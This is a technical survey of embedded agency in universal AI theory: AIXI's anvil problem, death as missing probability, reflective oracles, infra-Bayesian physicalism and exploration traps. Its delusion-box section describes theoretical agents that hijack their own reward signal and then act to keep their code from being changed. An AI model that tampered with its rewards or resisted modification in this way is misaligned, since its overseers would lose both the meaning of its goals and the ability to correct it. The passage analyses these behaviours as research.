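AIXI's optimality depends on excluding environments that reward an agent based on its code. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) consider environments that contain the agent's code. For any agent, one of these environments always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. No agent can therefore match every other agent in all of these environments, even in the long run.

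### Death as missing probability

The best-known objection to the boundary is the anvil problem. A robot runs AIXI on a computer in its head and considers dropping an anvil on its head to see what happens. The anvil would break the computer, and nothing would then choose the robot's actions. But AIXI's planning formula assumes that the agent will keep making the best choice at every step up to the horizon, so AIXI can predict a dark camera image but not that its own later choices will be worse, or that there will be none. *The Problem with AIXI* argues that even if AIXI can predict the readings of a sensor aimed at its own memory cells, it stays confident that damage to its body will never corrupt its memories.

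One reply is that it makes no difference whether percepts stop or continue forever as a blank screen with a fixed reward. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove a precise version of this. AIXI's hypotheses are semimeasures, whose probabilities can fall short of one, and Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability of death:

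$$L_\nu = 1-\sum_{e_t}\nu(e_t\mid \text{history},a_t).$$

They compare this with an environment that has no shortfall but contains a death state, in which the agent receives the same percept forever. If the reward in the death state is 0, each policy has the same value in one environment as in the other. AIXI therefore behaves as if death had a reward of 0, although its definition doesn't specify one.

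This makes the agent's attitude to death depend on the scale of its rewards. Normally, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best, because every policy gains or loses the same amount. Here, a policy that leads the interaction to end sooner collects the constant fewer times. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example with two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 1, and the risky one gives 2, but each time the agent takes the risky action, the interaction has a probability of one half of ending before the reward arrives. The reward at step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$.

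Always playing safe is worth $\sum_t 2^{-t}=1$. Always taking the risk is worth $\sum_t 2\cdot 2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t}=2/3$, so the safe policy is better. Subtracting 3 from both rewards makes them −2 and −1. The safe policy is then worth −2 and the risky one −1/3, so the risky policy is better.

Martin and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent that knows its environment avoids any action that leads to certain death if rewards are never negative, and takes such an action as soon as one is available if all rewards are negative. They suggest that negative rewards might serve as a safety device, since the agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of improving itself further, but they add that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous.

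An agent that has to learn its environment faces another problem, because surviving always counts as evidence of safety. Suppose that every day carries a 10 percent risk of death, and that a rival hypothesis predicts the same percepts without the risk. If the two hypotheses start with equal weight, after 50 days of survival the rival has $0.9^{-50}$, or about 194, times the weight of the true one. Only the agent's death could favour the true hypothesis, and the agent cannot learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death tends to zero along the path it follows, however dangerous that path is. AIXI may still believe that other actions would kill it. For example, an agent that never jumps off a cliff gets no evidence that jumping is safe.

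Wyeth and Hutter doubt that missing probability has much to do with death. It comes from programs that stall, which no algorithm can completely filter out, and a program can stall for reasons unrelated to the agent's destruction. They propose treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next, and they study an agent that assumes the worst continuation its rewards allow. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation is 0 forever, and the values are the same as under the death interpretation. In the two-action example, however, the lowest reward is 1. The agent therefore assumes it will receive 1 per step after the break, so the risky policy is worth 4/3 and beats the safe one. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst.

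### The delusion box

An agent can also use its actions to control what it perceives. AIXI receives its reward through the same channel as a camera image. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) adds a delusion box to this channel. Every observation passes through the box before reaching the agent, and each action includes a short program that the box runs on the observation. At first, the box leaves observations unchanged.

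Suppose an agent maximizes reward, and rewards run from 0 to 1. Let $p$ be its probability that the box exists, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Programming the box to output a reward of 1 is worth at least $p$, while leaving it alone is worth at most $p\bar r+(1-p)$. The agent will therefore use the box if $p$ exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$, and may use it at lower values of $p$. If $\bar r$ is 0.5, that threshold is 2/3.

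Ring and Orseau compare this agent with three others. They then also let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code, and introduce a survival agent whose only aim is to keep its code unchanged.

| Agent | What it does with the box | What it does if its code is also at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning: maximizes reward | sets its reward to 1 and keeps its other information | acts like the survival agent |
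| Goal-seeking: wants certain observations, the sooner the better | feeds itself the shortest sequence that meets the goal | may look for a safe place first, or pursue the goal without the box |
| Prediction-seeking: maximizes correct predictions | feeds itself a predictable sequence | acts much like the survival agent, but the box blinds it to danger |
| Knowledge-seeking: rules out as many possible environments as it can | does not use it consistently, because its own output teaches it nothing | protects its code and keeps investigating |

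Once the reward-maximizer has used the box to fix its reward at 1, it can lose that reward only if its code is changed, so it acts to protect its code and becomes a survival agent. Ring and Orseau show this for a special case in which the only possible replacement code is a simple program that always sets the reward to 0. They present most of their conclusions as arguments rather than theorems.

The delusion box does not contradict any theorem about AIXI. An environment with the box is still a computable function from actions to percepts, and AIXI still maximizes its reward there. The designers lose out, because they wanted the reward to stand for something in the world. Using rewards spares them from describing their goal in terms of objects, but it ties the goal to a signal that the agent may come to control. Ring and Orseau conclude that the knowledge-seeking agent may be the best suited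 to general intelligence in the real world. Their argument shows that the agent would stay interested in that world, but not that it would do anything people wanted beyond finding things out.

### One distribution for actions and percepts

The most direct way to bring AIXI into its world is to treat its actions as more data to explain. In their other 2025 paper, on failures of embeddedness, Wyeth and Hutter define an agent of this kind, joint AIXI. It applies one universal prior $\xi$ to the whole interleaved history of actions and percepts, and predicts the next percept with

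$$\xi(e_t\mid a_1e_1\cdots a_t)=\frac{\xi(a_1e_1\cdots a_te_t)}{\xi(a_1e_1\cdots a_t)}.$$

Joint AIXI then plans as AIXI does. A hypothesis now gains weight by predicting the agent's actions, so each action is evidence about the world. Joint AIXI therefore follows a form of evidential decision theory. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes the model as an illustration of what goes wrong with this approach, not as a proposed solution.

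Wyeth and Hutter test it on an environment that echoes the agent's action, so the agent perceives 1 if it outputs 1 and 0 if it outputs 0. Ordinary AIXI learns this easily because dominance applies. A 10-bit echo program keeps the total probability of the correct percepts at 1/1,024 or more, whatever the actions are.

Joint AIXI lacks this floor because its hypotheses must also account for the actions. Wyeth and Hutter adapt a 2011 result by Tor Lattimore and colleagues to prove that, for some sequence of actions, the predictor never settles on the echo and the total probability of the correct percepts falls to zero. No program can generate such a sequence, because a short program could then generate the whole history, which would restore the floor.

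The cause is again missing probability. A program can print the agent's latest action correctly and then run forever without printing a percept. It gains weight for predicting the action but contributes nothing to the prediction of the next percept. Suppose that programs with 60 percent of the weight predict the echo, programs with 0.1 percent predict the opposite, and the rest never print a percept. The correct percept then gets a probability of only 0.6, even though almost no weight is on the wrong one.

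Normalising the predictor, so that its predictions sum to one, leaves out the stalled programs. In this example, the probability of the correct percept rises to 0.6/0.601, or about 0.998. Wyeth and Hutter prove that with this change, the probability joint AIXI gives to the correct percept approaches one in every deterministic environment in the class, for any sequence of actions, as long as the percepts never stop. The proof requires the next percept to be computable from the history, so it does not cover environments that involve chance. Wyeth and Hutter think the result is unlikely to extend to those environments, but the question is open. The theorem also gives no limit on the number of errors, unlike the bounds for Solomonoff's predictor.

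Both theorems treat the actions as chosen by an opponent. Wyeth and Hutter use this worst case because joint AIXI is harder to compute than anything in its own hypothesis class, so it is difficult to prove anything useful about the actions it would take. The negative theorem therefore does not establish whether joint AIXI would ever choose the sequence of actions that misleads it. The positive theorem has to hold even for sequences the agent would never choose, which may be why it covers only deterministic environments. It also concerns predictions about the actions taken, so it does not show that joint AIXI learns to behave well.

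One variant avoids the difficulty with the echo by converting every joint hypothesis into a function from actions to percepts before mixing them, then adjusting the weights only according to how well each hypothesis predicts percepts. Wyeth and Hutter show that, up to a constant factor, this mixture gives every sequence of percepts at least as much probability as ordinary AIXI's mixture does, which restores the floor. In all these versions, the computation that selects the actions still happens outside every hypothesis, a gap that reflective oracles and self-predicting agents are meant to close.

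### Damage that happens only once

Defenders of AIXI reply that a learning agent drops hypotheses that make wrong predictions, so it can start with a false picture of itself and still end up acting sensibly. Suppose AIXI controls a robot, and from step 718 onwards a fault makes the left arm move whenever AIXI chooses to move the right one. The mapping from actions to percepts is still computable, so AIXI discards the programs that predicted otherwise and learns to compensate. The same holds for any computable fault in the sensors or motors.

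The reply works for damage that leaves the agent able to continue, but the anvil is a trap, meaning that no later action can recover the value lost. Suppose two programs fit everything AIXI has seen, but a 1,000-bit program predicts that rewards stop after the anvil falls, while a 990-bit program predicts that they continue. The shorter program has 1,024 times the weight, and this ratio stays the same until the anvil lands because both programs make the same predictions up to then. The error bounds do not help because they limit the number of errors, not the value lost to each one. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) gives the general rule that AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it does not take.

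AIXI might still get this right. If it has seen a hammer crush a spare camera and a loose battery dim its own sensors, the shortest program for that record may describe how heavy objects break machines. An exception for anvils would make the program longer, so most of the weight would go to programs without one, and AIXI would be cautious. *The Problem with AIXI* also discusses Hutter's suggestion that a person watch the agent and control its rewards. This trainer can warn the agent by lowering the reward as soon as the agent starts to lift the anvil, since punishment after the anvil has fallen would be too late. This protects the agent from dangers that its trainers foresee, and from others that resemble them closely enough.

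Harmless tampering could teach AIXI more about threats to its hardware, but ordinary AIXI draws the wrong conclusion from it. If engineers briefly interfere with its hardware and make it output a bad action, AIXI takes that action as given, as if someone else had briefly chosen for it. One proposed variant ignores the record of its past actions and recomputes, from its percepts, what it would have chosen. If it can also see what its body did, it will notice that the two differ and look for a law that explains the difference. A law under which a small probe briefly disturbs its actions may well imply that an anvil would disturb them permanently. This variant can therefore learn to protect its hardware without representing its choices as products of that hardware, provided that someone first arranges the harmless damage.

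Other researchers want a learner whose hypotheses include the learner itself. *Embedded Agency* calls the problem of building one naturalized induction and explains why Bayesian updating is a poor fit for it. A Bayesian agent has to start out large enough to model many ways the whole world might be and then rule some of them out, which is impossible for an agent smaller than the world. According to the standard argument for Bayesian updating, though, an agent that follows any other rule will act at different times in ways that work at least slightly against each other.

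### Space-time embedded intelligence

Orseau and Ring remove the boundary by making the agent a string of bits inside the environment, which the environment itself computes. Let $\pi_1$ be the agent's initial program and $\pi_t$ the contents of its part of the world at step $t$. The best agent is

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{l}}V(\pi_1),$$

$$V(\pi_{1:t-1})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{1:t-1})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big].$$

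$\Pi^{l}$ is the set of programs of at most $l$ bits, $\rho$ gives the probability of each next state, $u$ is the utility of the history so far, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$. Unlike AIXI's formula, this one has no actions or percepts, and it maximizes only over the initial program instead of at each step. After that, the world evolves according to $\rho$. The formula needs no separate limit on computing time, because the agent computes only as fast as its world allows.

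Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. The agent is the initial pattern in one square region of the grid. Part of the pattern is its "heart", and utility is 1 for every step on which the heart is intact. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy it. The best agent is the starting pattern whose heart survives longest on average, and such a pattern may have to detect and dodge gliders. An anvil needs no special treatment in this setting because it is also made of cells.

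The theory no longer explains how an agent chooses. It ranks possible starting programs but gives no guidance for an agent that is already running, and Orseau and Ring accept that it makes reasoning about an agent's actions less explicit. They say that whoever writes the initial program makes the real choice, and add that the programmers are part of the environment too. The formula does not represent the programmers this way, so it still describes the decision from outside the world. It also requires $\rho$, a good probability distribution over how the universe evolves, which Orseau and Ring say we greatly lack. Wyeth and Hutter grant that the theory seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they are not convinced it is useful because it assumes so little.

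### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's infra-Bayesian physicalism (2021) keeps an agent that learns and chooses. It builds on infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy says in a podcast interview (AXRP episode 14, 2022) is meant for cases where we can't assume the learner's hypothesis class includes the true environment. A hypothesis in this theory is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. For example, it might fix the chance of rain on even days and leave odd days open. The agent judges each policy by the worst case in the set, so it can use a partial description of a world too large to model in full.

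A physicalist hypothesis jointly describes the physical state of the universe and the output of every program in some large collection. It has no input or output channel for the agent. Instead, a mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines which programs the universe is running. Roughly, the universe runs a program if a different output from that program would have meant different physical facts.

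Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.2 if it is 0. The difference is 0.7, and the transform gives a probability of at least 0.7 that the universe runs the program. This comparison requires a hypothesis that leaves the program's output open, so an ordinary Bayesian who is already certain of the output can't make it.

The agent can apply the same test to its own program. It locates itself wherever physical facts depend on the program's output, and it affects the world through that dependence. If no later physical facts depend on its program, the agent is dead. Death is therefore an ordinary physical possibility that the agent can foresee without having survived anything similar.

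A drawback of the theory is that it restricts what the agent can want. The transform can establish that the universe runs a program but can't rule it out, because a closer look at the physics might always reveal the program running. An agent that assumes the worst would have to treat any program it didn't want run as already running, whatever it did, so that preference could not guide its choices. The theory therefore requires that running more programs never makes things worse, which implies that no world can be worse than nothing and that an extra copy of the world can never do harm. For example, an agent that cares only about being in a red room or a green room may prefer one to the other, but it must consider being in both at least as good as being in either, and being in neither the worst outcome.

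People do not seem to have the preferences that Kosoy's physicalist theory requires, since they can easily imagine lives and worlds worse than none. Kosoy regards this as the strongest objection to the theory and has not found a solution without some strange philosophical consequence. AIXI's designers could reverse its attitude to death by subtracting a constant from its rewards, but for a physicalist agent that cares only about its own experiences, death is the worst outcome however the rewards are scaled. The 2021 version of the theory also works mainly with finite sets of states and a finite horizon, and it has no theorem about how fast such an agent learns.

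## A world with no equal of the agent in it

AIXI's hypothesis class contains every environment that a program can approximate from below, but AIXI itself is harder to compute than anything in that class. This causes no problem when the environment is the weather or a chess program. If the environment contains a second AIXI, however, it lies outside the class. The weighted sum used to prove dominance then has no term for the true environment, and the convergence theorems no longer apply.

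### Why AIXI is outside its own class

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI is not limit computable. A quantity is limit computable if a program can print a series of guesses that eventually settles on it, even if the guesses go down as well as up and there may be no way to tell when they have settled. Limit computability is the weakest sense in which an ordinary computer can approximate anything.

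Ties between actions are one obstacle to computing AIXI's choices. AIXI must pick the action with the highest value, but a computer can only estimate the values. If two actions have exactly equal value, the one with the higher estimate may keep changing forever, so the computer never settles on a choice. The infinite horizon is another obstacle, because one standard definition of value counts only futures in which the percepts never stop, and no finite computation can establish that a program will keep producing them.

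Leike and Hutter avoid both problems with an agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best and defines value one step at a time. That agent is limit computable but, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out, still not lower semicomputable, so a world that contains it remains outside AIXI's class.

### Two players who predict each other

In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose each player has a program that reads the other's source code and tries to predict the other's next move. The first player copies the predicted move, and the second does the opposite. If both predictions were correct, the coins would match and differ at once, so at least one program must make a mistake or never finish.

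If two programs each simulate the other, neither finishes, because the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on. A faster computer helps a player only if the opponent doesn't also have one.

In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players do learn to predict each other if each gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually follow, a condition they called a grain of truth. The players repeat a known game forever, and each has a prior over the others' strategies and plays the best response to its beliefs. Under this condition, their play approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could gain more than a small amount by changing its own.

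Realizability is harder to satisfy here than in weather forecasting because the true world includes other learners. Each learner's strategy depends on its prior, so the hypothesis class must contain the best responses to beliefs about that same class.

A small class of strategies can contain a best response to every mixture of its members. One example comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where in each round a player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The class consists of the strategies that cooperate until a chosen round, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) notes that the class loses this property if tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is added. The best response is then outside the class,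 and adding it changes the best responses again.

John Nachbar showed in 1997 and 2005 that the difficulty is general. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, list four properties that no class of strategies can combine in games like matching pennies:

- Each player learns to predict the other.
- Simple changes to a strategy, such as swapping heads and tails, give another strategy in the class.
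- For every strategy that randomizes, the class has a deterministic one that only ever takes actions to which the first gives more than some fixed probability.
- Each player always has a nearly best response in the class.

Roughly, an opponent who can learn a deterministic strategy can also beat it, so the strategy stops being a good response. Dean Foster and Peyton Young described another obstacle in 2001. If the payoffs change by small random amounts, the two actions almost never have exactly equal value, so a rational player has no reason to randomize. The players then either fail to predict each other or fail to exploit what they predict.

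### An oracle that answers questions about its own users

An oracle is an imaginary device that a Turing machine can consult. The usual kind answers questions only about machines that lack access to it, so questions about machines that use it require a second oracle, questions about machines that use the second require a third, and so on without end. In 2015 Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles, which answer questions about machines that consult the same oracle.

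Each question names a machine $T$ that can flip coins, an input $x$ and a fraction $p$: does $T$, given $x$, print 1 with probability greater than $p$? The oracle must follow two rules:

$$P(T\text{ prints }1)>p\;\Rightarrow\;\text{yes},\qquad P(T\text{ prints }0)>1-p\;\Rightarrow\;\text{no}.$$

If neither rule applies, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random. Suppose a machine prints 1 with probability 0.5, prints 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer yes for any $p$ below 0.5 and no for any $p$ above 0.7. For $p$ from 0.5 to 0.7, it may give either answer.

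This freedom prevents a contradiction. Suppose a machine asks the oracle whether the machine will print 1 with probability greater than one half, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability $q$, the machine prints 1 with probability $1-q$.

- If $1-q$ is more than 1/2, the first rule requires $q=1$, which makes $1-q$ equal to 0.
- If $1-q$ is less than 1/2, the machine prints 0 with probability above 1/2, so the second rule requires $q=0$, which makes $1-q$ equal to 1.

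Only $q=1/2$ is left. The oracle then answers at random, so the machine prints 1 half the time and neither rule applies. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that some oracle satisfies the rules for all machines at once.

A player can now work out an opponent's probabilities without simulating the opponent. It asks the oracle whether a probability exceeds 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4, and after ten questions it has the probability to within about a thousandth. It can also use the oracle to choose its action. If heads is worth 0.7 and tails 0.4, it describes a machine that prints 1 with probability (0.7 − 0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.65 and asks whether that probability exceeds 1/2. The answer is yes, so it plays heads. If the two values are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may answer at random. Both actions are then equally good, so the ties that made AIXI so hard to compute no longer matter.

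Leike and colleagues use these steps to prove that the class of all machines with a reflective oracle contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. It also contains every computable strategy. Nachbar's result does not apply to the class because it lacks his third property. One of its strategies consults the oracle in round $t$ about the $t$-th machine on a list of all machines, and does the opposite. So in at least one round, every deterministic machine in the class takes an action to which this strategy gives probability zero.

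Foster and Young's argument fails for a different reason. The class is countable, so it cannot include payoffs altered by arbitrary real numbers, and where the oracle's answers are left free, they can make the values of two actions exactly equal. Equilibrium in matching pennies depends on this equality, which the shared oracle provides.

### What the players learn, and what they must share

Wyeth and colleagues prove that Bayesian players with beliefs over this class approach an approximate Nash equilibrium in any known, computable repeated game. The 2016 paper reached the same conclusion without constructing the class of strategies it needed. In matching pennies, players who care almost only about the current round eventually choose heads about half the time.

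If the players do not know the game, a grain of truth is not enough for them to reach equilibrium. Leike and colleagues describe a first player who repeats heads, heads, tails and a second who always shows heads. The first wins two rounds in three but would win every round by always showing heads. Each player's prior assigns a high probability to receiving zero reward forever after any departure from its own pattern, so neither tries one. Their play never reaches equilibrium, even though their forecasts for the path they follow are correct.

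Thompson sampling fixes this by forcing exploration. The player draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and draws again. Leike and colleagues prove that in any computable game where all players do this, the probability that each player's policy is nearly a best response tends to one. The equilibrium need not be good. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), points out that two such players may settle on permanent defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, since that is also a Nash equilibrium.

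These strategies are limit computable because at least one reflective oracle is. Leike and colleagues find this oracle with a search. At stage $k$, the program assigns probabilities, in multiples of $2^{-k}$, to the answers to the first $k$ questions. It then runs the machines in those questions for at most $k$ steps and checks whether the assignment satisfies the two rules. If an assignment passes but has no acceptable extension to stage $k+1$, the program backtracks. Each stage has finitely many possible assignments, so the program revises its choice at each stage only finitely often, but it cannot determine which revision is the last.

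The theorems also require every player to consult the same oracle. Reflective oracles can differ in their free answers, and Wyeth and colleagues note that any probability law is computable with some reflective oracle. A player with one oracle may therefore follow a strategy that no machine with another can reproduce, in which case the grain of truth is lost. They find it hard to justify a shared oracle among people, but speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

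### Agents that predict themselves

A lone agent that predicts its own behavior needs a "grain of truth" about itself, meaning that it must give some probability to the policy it actually follows. Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed such an agent, Self-AIXI, in 2023. It keeps one mixture over environments and another, its self-model, over the policies it might be following. It picks the action that looks best if it then behaves as its self-model predicts, rather than planning to the horizon. Each choice improves on the predicted policy, so the agent can learn to predict further improvements.

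Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI's behavior converges to AIXI's, assuming that the class of policies it considers includes its own, but they did not construct such a class. Wyeth and colleagues built one with a reflective oracle, but pointed out that the argument also needs a technical condition on behavior away from the agent's actual path. Nobody has shown that this condition holds for any pair of classes.

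Self-AIXI still learns about itself and its environment separately. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues give the agent a single set of beliefs about universes. A universe assigns probabilities to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, so it includes the agent. As in joint AIXI, the agent updates its beliefs on both its actions and its percepts. Its actions can then be evidence about similar agents.

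Let $\rho$ be the agent's mixture over universes and $\upsilon$ the true universe. The convergence theorem requires a constant $c>0$ such that

$$\rho(h)\geq c\,\upsilon(h)\quad\text{for every history }h.$$

Then, with probability one, the largest difference between the probabilities that $\rho$ and $\upsilon$ give to any future event tends to zero. To use these beliefs to choose actions, the agent must also give every possible history a positive probability, for the same reason that EDT needs a positive probability for every act. Including one universe that behaves completely at random is enough to ensure this.

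The first premise is much harder to meet than its counterpart for Solomonoff's predictor, because the true universe contains the agent. The agent's policy depends on its prior, so changing the prior changes the universe that the prior has to cover. Meulemans and colleagues meet the premise in two ways. One uses a reflective oracle, and the other uses the reflective universal inductor, a new device whose oracle answers questions only about the mixture's own predictions.

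Both devices have drawbacks. A reflective oracle assigns the missing probability of programs that stall to outputs arbitrarily, without regard for simplicity. The new device leaves that probability missing, but its machines must fix the number of queries they make before each bit of output. Its agents therefore plan a limited number of steps ahead and rely on their self-model for the rest. Each version of the new device also works for only one prior, while a reflective oracle can be used by agents with different priors. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the new device exists but leave open whether there is only one for each prior.

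### Limits on devices inside the world

Reflective oracles let equals learn each other's probabilities but not predict each other's individual moves. David Wolpert's *Physical limits of inference* (2008) shows that no physical device could make such predictions possible in general. In Wolpert's framework, a device has a setting, which represents the question, and a display that shows yes or no. To infer a yes-or-no fact, the device needs one setting in which the display always matches the fact and another, for the reversed question, in which it always shows the opposite.

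Suppose two devices could each infer the other's display, and every combination of their settings were possible. If the first were set to show the same display as the second, and the second to show the opposite of the first, the displays would have to both agree and differ, which is a contradiction like the one in matching pennies. The proof uses no law of physics and no limit on memory or speed, so it applies even in a deterministic world. But it assumes that the settings are independent. If the laws of nature prevented that combination of settings, both devices might be able to infer each other's display. The proof rules out only infallible inference, so it remains possible for two devices to usually be right about each other.

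According to the big world hypothesis, the world is larger than any agent in it, so an agent should keep adapting instead of looking for one final solution. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) derives this difference in size from the fact that the agent is part of the world. The paper's environment can run any program, and every part of it changes by the same local rule, as in the Game of Life. The agent is an automaton that occupies finitely many cells. However large it is, the environment around it is larger, and the agent sees only what crosses its own boundary. An automaton with 10 bits of memory has 1,024 internal states, so it must treat many different pasts alike.

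Lewandowski and colleagues then propose a goal, interactivity, which rewards behavior that grows more complex while staying predictable from the agent's past. An agent that stops learning does worse by this measure. In their experiments, deep nonlinear networks had difficulty sustaining interactivity, while deep linear networks sustained more of it as they grew. The size limit holds for any goal, but the result about agents that stop learning depends on a goal designed to reward continual adaptation. It does not show that an agent with some other goal must keep learning.

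### Hypotheses that leave things open

Infra-Bayesianism, on which Kosoy and Appel built their physicalist theory, needs only a partial description of the world to be true. Given one such description, a set $H$ of probability distributions, the agent chooses

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\mu\in H}\,\mathbf{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}[U],$$

the policy $\pi$ whose expected utility is highest in the worst case that $H$ allows.

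Suppose the first player in matching pennies uses the hypothesis $H$ that the opponent shows heads in every third round and could do anything in the others. The best policy shows heads in every third round and flips a fair coin otherwise. It wins (1 + 1/2 + 1/2)/3, or two thirds, of the rounds on average. The opponent may be a second AIXI or something even harder to compute, and no hypothesis needs to describe how it chooses its moves. The guarantee requires that the opponent cannot predict the coin flips.

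When the agent learns something, updating every distribution in the set separately can make it abandon a good plan. Suppose an urn holds one red ball and two others, each black or yellow in unknown proportions. One ticket pays 1 if the drawn ball is black or yellow, and another pays 1 if it is red or yellow. The first is worth 2/3 whatever the proportions, and the second may be worth only 1/3, so the agent prefers the first. Then it learns that the ball is not yellow. The chance of black might now be 0, while the chance of red is at least 1/3, so the agent would switch tickets, even though both pay the same if the ball is yellow. Kosoy and Appel, who set out the theory in a 2020 series of posts, attach to each distribution the payoff expected in the case that was ruled out, so that the agent keeps the first ticket.

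An agent that starts with many such hypotheses aims for a long-run reward at least as high as the best true one guarantees. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) proves bounds on the shortfall when the distribution in each round can be any member of the set and can depend on everything that has happened so far.

The realizability assumption is now weaker, but some hypothesis in the class must still be true. A hypothesis that allows every possible world is always true, but it guarantees only what the agent could secure in the worst one. Caution can also lead to worse results. If the opponent always shows heads and no hypothesis in the class specifies this, the infra-Bayesian player may keep winning only two thirds of the rounds, while an ordinary Bayesian with the right hypothesis would soon win nearly all of them.

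### How much computation each approach needs

| Approach | What must be true of the world | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective oracles | other agents and the game are machines that share one oracle | uncomputable, with approximations of unknown accuracy |
| Embedded universal predictive intelligence | the whole universe, agent included, is such a machine | also relies on an oracle; one version limits the questions per bit |
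| Embedded automaton | local rules that can run any program, in unlimited space | finite for the agent |
| Infra-Bayesian learning | at least one partial description is true | depends on the hypotheses, with no general limit |

Wyeth and Hutter regard unbounded computation as the main weakness of AIXI with a reflective oracle. They say it is unclear how such a theory would treat an agent that repeatedly improves itself, and self-improvement is a large part of what a physical agent might do with its own code.

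Limit computability is not enough for a real player, which has to move by a deadline. Two players could get the same provisional answers by running the same search for an oracle and stopping at the same step. But those answers may change later in the search, and the theorem gives no bound on how long the players would have to wait for final ones. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses can be simple enough for a small machine to use, since they may describe only a small part of the world. Finding the worst case can still be hard, and the formula for the best policy does not account for the time this takes.

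## Reversible mistakes and unlimited time

Solomonoff's predictor observes the next symbol whether or not it guessed right, so it learns from every mistake and loses little by making one. An agent observes only the results of the action it took. It may have to try another action to learn what that action does, and if the action is a trap, the agent finds out only when it can no longer recover.

### Two doors

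Suppose an agent faces two doors and can go through only one. In world A, the left door leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the right door leads to a reward of 0 forever. In world B, the rewards are swapped. Nothing about the doors shows which world the agent is in.

An agent that goes left with probability $p$ expects an average reward of $p$ in world A and $1-p$ in world B. At least one of these is 1/2 or less, while an agent that knew its world would get 1 in either, so no agent can be optimal in both. A predictor choosing between two programs recovers after one wrong guess. The agent learns which world it is in just as quickly, but if it has gone through the wrong door, it can't use that knowledge to improve its reward.

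An agent's regret is the expected reward it loses by not following the best policy for the true environment. Learning theorists usually ask for sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than time, so the average loss per step tends to zero. Here the regret after $T$ steps is at least $T/2$ in one of the two worlds.

AIXI's hypothesis class contains worlds like these for every choice an agent could make, which makes one of AIXI's best-known optimality results trivial. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* proves that every policy is Pareto optimal, including one that never does anything. This is because, for any two policies that act differently at some point, some computable environment leads to that point and then gives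 a reward of 1 forever after the first policy's action and 0 forever after the second's.

### Why AIXI stops exploring

A weaker goal is to do as well as possible from wherever the agent has ended up. Let $V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h)$ be the expected future reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$ after history $h$, discounted and rescaled so that a reward of 1 forever is worth 1. Let $V^{*}_{\mu}(h)$ be the highest value any policy could have from there. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment in the class,

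$$V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\;\to\;0 .$$

This gap tends to zero with probability one in the strong version, and its average over time does in the weak version. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) points out that an agent in an inescapable "hell" satisfies the definition, since every policy does equally badly there. An agent that picks the wrong door is therefore optimal by this definition from its second step.

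Hutter conjectured that AIXI meets the weak version in all computable environments. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 and returned to the question in *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013). AIXI fails because it eventually stops exploring.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a small example in which an agent has two actions. One always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to that step never coming, 1/4 to its being step 0, and less to each later step. It weights each step's reward at 90 percent of the weight of the one before.

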